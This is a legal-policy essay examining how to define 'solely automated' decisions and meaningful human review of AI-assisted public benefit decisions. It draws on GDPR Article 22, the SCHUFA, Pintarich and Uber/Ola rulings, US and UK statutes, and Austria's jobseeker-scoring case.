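The argument for barring only decisions made solely by machine is mostly practical. A supplier can check a workflow diagram to see whether the model's output goes to a person before a decision letter is sent, but it cannot judge how carefully each caseworker reads. The agency can make the same check before it signs the contract, which matters because it could lose access to the model if it breaches the terms. A ministry that pays pensions through an AI system will not want its service to depend on whether a company's lawyers find its review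 "meaningful" enough.

The line also permits decision aids. A model that reads payslips or flags a missing tenancy agreement can help the caseworker reach a better judgment. If using any such tool made a decision count as automated, a cautious agency might switch them all off, and claimants would wait longer without getting fairer decisions.

Past failures also give the view some support. Robodebt raised debts with no official involved, and in Michigan the computer alone made about 34,000 of the fraud findings that the agency later reversed. A ban on solely automated decisions would have covered all of these and been easy to explain to the agencies in advance.

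### How "solely" entered European law

The wording goes back to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under that law, no court decision assessing a person's conduct could rest on automated processing that produced a profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions assessing conduct could use such processing, but not as their *sole* basis. Anthropic's current policy has a similar split between criminal justice and areas such as public benefits.

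The European Union adopted only the looser rule. Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The right applied only to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person.

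When the European Commission first proposed the directive in 1990, it said it aimed to protect people's right to take part in decisions that matter to them (quoted in De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024, *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA (C-634/21)*). It feared that powerful institutions with detailed data profiles would deprive people of any influence over the outcome. In its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission also warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result and so give up responsibility.

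The Commission described the problem of the hurried caseworker more than thirty years ago, but the word "solely" does little to solve it. A claimant has no more influence over a refusal that a clerk approves without reading than over one that software sends automatically.

### The conditions and exceptions in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced Article 15 with its own Article 22. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The refusal of housing assistance is clearly a decision with a significant effect, so Article 22 applies if the refusal was based solely on automated processing.

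The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary that draws mainly on German law, even a simple if-then program can make a decision. Using software that applies a fixed formula would therefore not by itself exempt a customer, though it might under Anthropic's policy. But the program must evaluate the person to some degree, so a door that only matches fingerprints does not count.

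The same commentary treats some early steps as too minor to count, such as automatically pre-selecting job applicants for a later human decision. By that reasoning, Article 22 might not have covered the Dutch model that selected families for investigation, even though its selections determined which families risked a demand for repayment.

Even when a case meets all the conditions, Article 22 allows the decision in three situations:

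- It is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

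For a government customer, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. The preamble lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the uses a law may authorise, and MiDAS was a fraud-detection system. Germany already lets its authorities issue fully automated administrative acts where the law leaves no discretion. If a supplier copied all of Article 22 into a contract, the customer's legislature could lift the ban by passing a statute. If the supplier copied only the first paragraph, the contract would forbid uses that European law permits. Either choice is defensible, but the parties should make it deliberately, because a bare reference to "solely automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22" leaves room to argue about whether the exceptions apply.

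### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions, and for years lawyers disagreed about what that meant. If it was only a right to object, the housing office could let software refuse claims and would have to redo one by hand only when somebody complained. If it was a ban, the office would need one of the exceptions before it automated any of these decisions.

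Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, writes that the majority read the article as a ban, an interpretation the EU's data protection authorities had endorsed in joint guidelines. A minority, including the legal scholar Luca Tosoni, read it as a right that people had to invoke themselves.

The minority relied mainly on the wording. De Cooman and Dejaer point out that a 2016 directive on police data explicitly prohibits solely automated decisions, so legislators evidently knew how to write a ban when they wanted one. But the directive's preamble describes the rule as a right, which weakens the comparison.

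The better argument for a ban comes from the exception for consent. If an organisation could automate freely until somebody objected, it would have little reason to ask for explicit consent first. The 1995 directive had no such exception, so its addition suggests that legislators thought they were writing a prohibition. Also, in practice, people cannot object to an automated decision if they do not know that software made it.

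In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it. The state failures suggest that the court was right. Many of the people whom Michigan accused never saw the agency's questionnaire, and Robodebt used the averaged figure when people did not reply. A contract that allowed automated refusals unless the claimant opted out would depend on people like these to respond.

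### The EU's proposal to reword it

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would have allowed solely automated decisions that met the listed conditions, instead of granting people a right against such decisions. After the 2023 judgment, this would have changed the tone more than the substance. The more practical change would have let a company claim that an automated decision was "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

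Some lawyers and the German commentary already read the exception that way. Others thought automation was merely convenient if an employee could do the job.

Member states resisted part of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that by May the governments' draft preamble again described a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machine. But that draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still stated that a company may automate a decision a human could have taken.

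The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported that month, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, which it must do before talks can begin. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for this one. Article 22 keeps its original wording until the two sides agree.

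The outcome of this dispute matters less than it might seem for a contract with a public agency. Agencies mostly decide benefits under statute, so the contract exception would chiefly help banks, insurers and other companies. The Commission's version also kept the word "solely". A supplier that wants a stable rule should still write out the rule in the contract, because a reference to Article 22 "as amended" would adopt whatever the negotiators agree on.

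### The German court and the credit score

Germany's Federal Court of Justice stated the narrow reading most clearly in a ruling of 28 January 2014, also about SCHUFA. A woman at first could not finance a car because SCHUFA had supplied inaccurate information about her. She wanted to know how it calculated her score, including how it weighted each factor. The court ruled that SCHUFA had to disclose the data it held on her but could keep the formula secret.

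Part of her case depended on whether the score was itself an automated decision under the German law that implemented Article 15. The court held that it was not. A lender made an automated decision only if it relied exclusively on the score, without examining the substance further. The rule did not apply if the score was merely a basis on which a person made the final decision.

This division of labour makes sense because SCHUFA did not know what car the woman wanted or what the lender's policy was, and it did not refuse her anything. An AI supplier could make the same argument about a risk score of 82 in the housing office.

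Each organisation can then leave the explanation to the other. The credit agency need not explain the score as a decision because it decided nothing, and the bank cannot explain the score because it does not have the formula. The German court that referred the 2023 case to the Court of Justice called this a gap in legal protection, according to the judgment reproduced by Noguera (2024) in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. The Court of Justice closed much of the gap by holding that a score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

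The 2014 ruling was also less generous to lenders than its reputation suggests, because a decision still counted as automated unless someone had examined its substance. But according to Noguera, companies before 2023 assumed that a human step at the end was enough to keep them outside Article 22, even if the decision relied heavily on the score.

### Pintarich and the letter that was not a decision

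The word "decision" can be as hard to interpret as "solely". In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a dispute about a computer-generated letter, Australia's Federal Court had to determine whether the tax office had made a decision.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in a deputy commissioner's name agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 if he paid by the end of January. The letter said this included interest. He paid on those terms, but the tax office later said he still owed a large amount of interest. An official had entered information into a template system that generated the letter, but had not decided to waive the remaining interest.

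Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached, so the state could disown it. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up as technology changed how agencies make decisions. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

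The majority's concern was reasonable, since a template error could otherwise commit the government to waiving any sum. But the cost of the error fell on the person who could not see how the letter was produced.

The test would defeat the purpose of a use restriction. Suppose a contract forbids the customer to "automate high-stakes decisions" and defines a decision as "a determination reached by an authorised official". If software then refuses a housing claim, no official has reached a determination, so under the contract the customer has not automated a decision. The ban is least likely to apply where automation is most complete. This could happen without bad faith by the agency, because many statutes describe decisions as things that officials do, and a drafter could easily copy the phrase.

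Defining a decision by what happens to the person avoids this. A refusal, a reduction or a blocked payment would count even if nobody had thought about it. Australia's social security legislation takes a related approach by treating a decision made by an authorised computer program as the decision of the department's head. This stops a department from arguing that its computer's output was never a decision, though it did not prevent Robodebt.

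### What one click does to the rule

If "decision" is properly defined, a ban limited to decisions made solely by machine would cover the overnight refusals. But the county could comply by having the caseworker go back to clicking "approve".

For the cost of one salary, a larger agency that refuses 100,000 claims a year could take every refusal outside a literal ban. At the caseworker's pace of 420 a day, a single employee could approve them all in about 238 working days. If the software let her approve them in batches of 400, she would need only 250 clicks, which is less than a day's work. The agency could do this without changing the model, the data or the outcomes.

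A clerk's click of approval can even leave the claimant worse off. Under Article 22, a person who faces an automated decision based on a contract or on consent can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. If the clerk's approval means that the decision was not solely automated, the claimant loses those rights, even though the clerk may not have reviewed her case.

Defenders of the narrow view can partly answer this by noting that the click links a named official to each refusal, and an official who sees hundreds of strange results may complain, as Michigan's employees eventually did. This benefit is real but modest. Staff had taken part in thousands of Michigan's wrongful fraud findings, and a literal ban on solely automated decisions would have allowed all of those findings.

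Defenders of this view could also say that a sham approval should not count as human involvement. European law has moved in this direction. The German commentary requires a reviewer to have some discretion and actually use it, and in cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, Dutch judges looked at what the reviewers had really done. But a supplier that adopts this answer can no longer rely on a workflow diagram to show that a decision wasn't made solely by machine. It has to find out what the caseworker could see, how long she had and whether she was free to disagree. The main attraction of the narrow rule was that it made these inquiries unnecessary.

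## The view that human review counts only when it is real

On this view, a decision falls outside the ban only if a person really reviews it. The housing refusal would still count as automated if the caseworker had only one minute and a summary before clicking to approve it, even though her name is on it. The contract therefore has to define what counts as real review.

The best argument for this view is that a claimant needs a reviewer who can act on her explanation. She may explain that the "possible undeclared income" was her cousin repaying a loan. The system wasn't designed for that situation, so the explanation can help her only if it reaches an official who is free to grant the claim. If he refuses, he can also tell her why, whereas an official who had to agree with the system could only tell her what was on the screen.

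Public law already contains a version of this idea. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions under UK law, lists a rule against unlawfully fettering discretion among the duties of public bodies. Roughly, an official who must by law weigh a case may not commit to an answer in advance.

Supporters also think the law can specify what real review requires. Courts routinely decide whether a hearing was fair or whether a surgeon took reasonable care, even though neither question has a precise answer. European regulators, a Dutch court and several legislatures have now tried to set a similar standard for human review.

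### What European regulators refuse to count

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, known as WP251, in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. They warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

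*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, repeats a passage saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" to count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, how far people are involved and at what stage.

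WP251 gives an example of review that counts, in which a system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision. The county caseworker would fail this test, because her screen shows only the claimant's name and the model's conclusion. She would need to consider something else, such as the bank statements or the claimant's own account of the money.

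The guidelines are less helpful about "actual influence". If a reviewer reads every file carefully and agrees each time because the model is right, she has no visible influence on any result, and her records may look the same as those of a colleague who never opens a file. In March 2025, seven years after the revision, the Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

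The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight by its results. It describes such oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS 2025). That is a sensible aim for an agency designing its process, but it would be awkward as a contract term. If the system is accurate, a careful reviewer might go a month without improving any decisions, and the customer would then be in breach.

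### Uber, Ola and the risk team in Kraków

In three linked rulings of 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as real review. According to Metikoš's Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had sent four of the drivers messages deactivating their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no specific details of what the driver had done. Uber told all four that the decision was final, and they lost their income from the platform.

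Uber replied that people had made these decisions and that its staff had investigated every case manually. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team in Kraków then took the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal.

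On paper, this process was better than most government review because it had specialist staff, a duty to look at other evidence and a second reviewer. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the two employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account, and that in 2021 the lower court accepted Uber's explanation as showing "meaningful human intervention".

The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

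The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

Uber lost because it had to prove that its Kraków staff had used their training and authority, and it described its procedure instead of giving evidence about the three drivers. The court did not find that the staff lacked either. A contract could assign the burden of proof in the same way. The county would then have to show what its caseworker did with the woman's file, and the supplier would not have to prove that the caseworker did nothing.

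The interview is a crude test of whether human review is real. A manager could make a five-minute call after the team had already decided, while a diligent reviewer might resolve a case from documents without calling anyone. But contacting the person is a good way to learn facts the software lacks, especially in fraud cases, where there may be an innocent explanation. Michigan, for example, reversed some of its fraud findings after it reached the claimant.

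The Ola ruling was more about scores than dismissals. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated trips. The court treated fraud scores as automated decisions, even though a score does not by itself remove anyone from the platform.

### What the drivers gained, and what the interviewed driver lost

The three drivers whose cases received only symbolic human review won a right to information. Metikoš reports that the court expected companies to disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the affected person to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola could not withhold all the information by citing trade secrets.

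However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the interviewed driver's request failed. Metikoš criticises this limit and notes that Austria's regulator had granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. People may need an explanation just as much when an employee made the final decision but an algorithm played a crucial part in it.

This gives companies an incentive to exaggerate human review, because a company that can show some review avoids the restriction on automated decisions and also has less to explain. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suspect that people will learn "not much" about decisions that lose GDPR protection because a person took part. A supplier can avoid this problem by requiring customers to give notice and reasons for every adverse decision that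 its model helped to produce, whether or not the review was real. A customer would then gain less by exaggerating its caseworker's role.

Uber was slow to comply with the ruling. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022.

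According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had since stopped the violations. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber has appealed and that its spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews.

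The temporary suspensions are the most relevant part of this case for a government contract. A person might examine the evidence thoroughly the following week, but by then the driver would have lost a week's income from Uber. The county would harm the housing claimant in the same way if its software froze an interim payment and a caseworker looked at the file ten days later. Real review therefore has to come before the harm, except perhaps where delay would endanger somebody.

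### Three legal definitions compared

California, New York and the United Kingdom have each put a version of this view into law. All three require a human reviewer to do more than be present, but they differ on what the reviewer must look at.

California has the most concrete definition, in regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's consumer privacy law. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on housing, jobs or loans, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. Those rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations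 bind businesses, so a county office would have to meet this standard only if its contract required it.

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) became law in December 2024. As signed, it barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance, or in ways that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continuing human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limits and functions, be trained in its use, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. In February 2025 the legislature amended the act, shifting its emphasis to disclosure and an inventory of the AI tools that agencies use. It is therefore safer to use the original definition of human review as a drafting model than to cite it as a current duty of state agencies.

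The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 leaves the most room for interpretation. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Act now permits most solely automated decisions, provided that people receive information and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers may define meaningful involvement in further regulations, but its meaning was still unsettled when the study appeared in September 2026.

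The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has filled some of the gap with guidance. It expects reviewers to weigh a recommendation against all the available data, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. It also expects their involvement to influence the decision.

| Element | California regulations | New York act, as signed in 2024 | UK Act and regulator's guidance |
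|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To make or change the decision | To intervene in or alter the decision | To go against the recommendation (guidance) |
| Training or knowledge | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Understands risks, limits and functions, and has training | Competence (guidance) |
| Information considered | The output and any other relevant information | Not specified | All available data and additional factors (guidance) |
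| Power to change the result | Must rest on the reviewer's own analysis | Can approve, deny or modify | Real influence on the decision (guidance) |
| Time for each case | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Status in late 2026 | In force; rules on automated decisions bind existing users from 1 January 2027 | Amended in February 2025 towards disclosure | In force since February 2026; no settled definition of "meaningful" |

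These tests could give different results for the caseworker who has one minute per refusal. She fails California's because she has not analysed the bank statements, which are relevant to whether the woman had undeclared income. She could pass New York's if she has taken a course and is free to press "deny" or "approve". Under the UK Act, the result would depend on how much weight a court gave the regulator's guidance.

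The UK Act, like the Amsterdam ruling, can give firms an incentive to use token human review. Sargeant and colleagues warn that firms may add a person to satisfy the law while the software still makes the decision.

### A necessary link and a supervisor

These definitions all treat two different human roles as one. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the roles by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

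Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" only for a person without whose action the process stops, a role they compare to a gate. The county caseworker has this role if no refusal letter can go out until she clicks. If the process continues without her but she can step in to stop or change it, she is a supervisor, or "human on the loop", which they compare to a switch. The caseworker would have this role if the letters went out at five o'clock unless she objected.

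Small changes in software can turn a reviewer whose approval is required into one who can only veto. A system might block a payment only after she approves, or it might give her an hour to veto the block, in which case her silence has the same effect as her consent. A customer might describe both as human review.

A human reviewer can be a necessary link in a process and still be nominal. She is necessary if the process cannot finish without her, whether or not she thinks about the case or can affect the answer. The Arkansas nurses were necessary in this sense, yet they had no power over the number of hours. Baum and Laux make the same point about a person who must click "approve" for every decision but does so without real judgment, and who therefore oversees nothing even though the process requires the click.

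Baum and Laux argue that a capable supervisor may protect people better than a perfunctory human approval step. The test in Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act will instead require that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. Baum and Laux read this as requiring a supervisor with the preparation and ability to intervene.

Suppose the county replaced the caseworker who made 420 clicks a day with a supervisor who spent twenty minutes reading each of 21 complete files a day and could halt the whole queue. She would be more likely to discover that the model kept wrongly counting repaid loans as income. If she also had figures on whom the system selected, she might notice a pattern like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal.

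But the other 399 claimants would receive refusals that nobody had considered. Anyone who thinks people are owed a decision-maker who could have decided otherwise cannot accept supervision as a substitute. The supervisor protects claimants as a group, but each claimant still needs somebody to hear facts like the one about the cousin. A contract based on this view needs both roles, preferably filled by different people. Baum and Laux warn that a person who has to keep the process moving may become too close to it to criticise it. They suggest that where one employee must do both jobs, somebody independent should review the overall pattern.

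Their paper also helps to define what a reviewer needs to know. They ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgment independently, or only through the system's account of the case. A caseworker who reads only the model's summary is close to the second situation. She needs some evidence that has not passed through the model, and more time with the summary would not give her that.

### What a job description and a training certificate can satisfy

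If the supplier complains about the one-minute reviews, the county could change only its paperwork and still leave the caseworker with 420 refusals to review by the end of the day. It could add a line to her job description saying that she may depart from any recommendation. It could send her on a half-day course about the system and keep the certificate. It could also put a link to the full file on her screen, with a box to tick beside the words "I have considered all relevant information".

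On its face, the job description satisfies the authority element in all three jurisdictions. The certificate satisfies New York's training requirement and provides most of the knowledge that California and the UK regulator expect. New York's definition does not specify what the reviewer must read, so these two documents could be enough to meet it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* finds a similar weakness in EU law, which requires competence, training and authority but does too little to ensure the quality of the oversight.

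The requirement to consider information is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because it concerns what the caseworker did with this claim. The ticked box is only her statement that she considered the information. Similarly, Uber's protocol required staff to analyse other facts but did not show whether they had. A court could ask for evidence beyond the protocol, but most claimants never reach a court.

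Reviewers can also have formal authority to overrule the software but be discouraged from using it. Michigan's consultants proposed a system in which examiners would have to take a case to their manager only if they disagreed with the software. The county could also discourage disagreement by setting a daily target. A caseworker who spent an hour clearing one claimant would miss the target by sixty cases, and the authority in her job description would not help her at her next appraisal. To check whether reviewers have real authority, a supplier would have to ask what happens to staff who use it.

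None of the three definitions includes time for review, and the other elements mean little without it. If a fair look at a refusal takes twenty minutes, 420 refusals take 140 hours, or a day's work for twenty caseworkers. The county employs one caseworker, and neither training nor a change to her job description can give her the time she would need.

The strongest practical objection to this view is that real review may be too expensive. The county may have bought the model because it could not afford twenty caseworkers. If real review costs as much as deciding the claims by hand, requiring it could remove most of the reason to use the model, and claimants might wait months for a decision. Some critics add that the money would be wasted, because reviewers often defer to a machine even when they have time to disagree.

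### How defenders reply

Defenders can answer the complaint about paperwork by having the contract require a record of each refusal, rather than proof of the reviewer's authority and training, which an agency can document once for thousands of cases. The record would show which original documents the reviewer opened, whether the claimant had a chance to respond first, and why the reviewer agreed with the system. A customer that failed to produce it would lose the exemption. The supplier would still need ways to check that the record was accurate.

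Sargeant and colleagues make a similar proposal, for logs that show whether and why the reviewer agreed with the model. They think requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but caution that researchers do not yet know which kinds of documentation improve decisions. A model that recommends a refusal can now just as easily draft the reviewer's reasons for accepting it, so a written explanation is weaker evidence of real review than it was when reviewers had to write it themselves.

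Proponents of this view reply to the cost objection that the contract need not require twenty minutes of review for every claim. The county can let the model approve straightforward claims, as Anthropic's policy allows where the law permits, and move its staff to reviewing refusals. If staff still don't have enough time, the county can recommend fewer refusals or continue doubtful payments until someone has reviewed them. Both options cost money, but one-minute reviews save money by leaving people's cases unconsidered, and the agency should not be able to count that as review.

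A harder problem arises when the rule itself is wrong. In Michigan's interim review of cases with staff involvement, 72 per cent of the reversals came from the practice of averaging quarterly wages. An examiner who had to follow that practice would have reached the same wrong answer however long she spent on each file. Defenders of this view would therefore let the reviewer suspend a result and refer the rule to somebody who can change it. In Michigan, where a senior lawyer's objections went unheeded, this power might not have changed the outcome, but it would have kept the penalty from taking effect while managers considered the objection.

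Even when the law leaves officials no choice about the outcome, they usually have to establish the facts to which it applies, so it can still make sense to require a reviewer who could have decided otherwise. If the law says that income above a limit ends a benefit, the caseworker cannot waive the limit out of sympathy, but she usually has to establish what the income was. Similarly, if the housing rules are rigid about undeclared income, she may still have to decide whether a cousin's repayment of a loan was income.

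## The view that the weight of the machine's output decides

A reviewer can meet every condition for real review and still leave the outcome to the machine. Suppose the county gives its caseworker twenty minutes per file, the full bank statements and written authority to disagree, and she still refuses nearly every claim the model marks for refusal. Supporters of a weight test would count those refusals as automated if the model's output largely settled them. They look at how much the output affected the decision, and treat the signature, training and time spent only as evidence of that.

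The strongest version of the argument is causal. If the county refuses the woman's claim with a model score of 82, but would have granted it in the same circumstances with a score of 20, then the score decided the claim, whoever signed the letter. The caseworker's authority to disagree doesn't help her if the result follows the score anyway.

This test is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because rewriting a job description does not change how closely the county's refusals follow the model's output. The test also covers early stages that most suppliers' policies miss, such as the summary that described a cousin's repayment as "possible undeclared income".

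### The refused loan behind the SCHUFA judgment

The main legal authority for this view is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on SCHUFA's credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts whether a person will repay by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

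OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

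A German court had accepted SCHUFA's argument about its customers in 2014. The Wiesbaden court objected that this argument left nobody who was both obliged and able to explain the score. The CJEU agreed, and added that if the argument held, the scoring would also escape the GDPR's other safeguards for automated decisions, even though it was automated and significantly affected the claimant.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as the decision. It worked through the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

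- The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision may include a measure that significantly affects someone.
- SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, so the score was based solely on automated processing.
- The score significantly affected OQ because the lender "draws strongly" on such scores. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

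This reasoning treats the score as the decision, so the bank clerk plays no part in making it. What she does later matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on scores, whereas on the narrow reading her involvement could take the refusal outside Article 22. The third condition may fail if she often departs from the scores for good reasons, but her involvement makes no difference if she only clicks "approve".

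The threshold is not exact. German was the language of the case, and where the English text has "draws strongly", the German has *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". The English text also uses the phrase "determining role" for the score. A supplier that copied only "draws strongly" into a contract might set a lower threshold than it intended. The CJEU gave no minimum percentage. The phrase "in almost all cases" described the evidence in this case, and the judgment does not settle whether the threshold would be met if banks followed poor scores in seventy per cent of cases.

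The judgment still allows credit scoring under the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation, which that court seriously doubted.

An AI supplier also differs from SCHUFA, which calculated the scores itself and sold them. If a county runs a supplier's model on its own files, the county produces the score and would normally owe the claimant any explanation that is due. The part of the judgment that is useful for a contract is therefore its test of how much weight the score carries in the decision.

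### Explaining the refusal of a ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU said more about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her as not creditworthy. According to the judgment, the information that the company later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

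An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. An expert appointed by another court thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

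The CJEU held in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because these are not concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not adopt a general rule excluding such information.

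In the housing claim, the county might tell the woman that her score would have been 35 instead of 82 if the model had treated her cousin's payment as a loan repayment. She could then challenge the mistake with a letter from the cousin. This explanation shows how much the payment affected the score, but a weight test also requires evidence of how much the score affected the refusal. A county that can fully explain its model may still lack that evidence, because it may not know whether its caseworkers ever depart from the score.

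### Austria's system for sorting jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, gave courts a chance to apply the SCHUFA test to a government office. From 2016 the AMS developed a statistical model, AMAS, to estimate a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties and previous career. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects.

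A jobseeker's group affected what help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the middle group received intensive support, while those in the lowest could use 90 to 95 per cent of the measures but not expensive specialist training. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with each person and make the final classification themselves.

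In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, when the AMS had planned to require advisers to use it. The authority argued that the AMS lacked a proper legal basis and that hurried advisers might routinely adopt the computer's result. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December because internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers.

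Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, set that ruling aside. It pointed out that the lender in the SCHUFA case had also made the final decision. The guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the model, but the model could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else the advisers considered, or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back.

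This extension of the SCHUFA test matters for government contracts. The CJEU had been concerned about a gap between two organisations, one with the formula and the other with the power to refuse. The AMS had both, yet the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same test. On that reasoning, a county that runs its own model could not avoid the test by having one office produce the score and another sign the decision.

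The AMS won in the end, when the Federal Administrative Court found in September 2025 that its advisers had a substantive role. They interviewed each jobseeker before classifying them, could see an explanation of the model's result, and could ask a specialist in their office to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections. In the translation PPC Land quotes, the court said advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computed value in each individual case. Managers could also monitor how often advisers changed the model's result and intervene if someone routinely accepted it.

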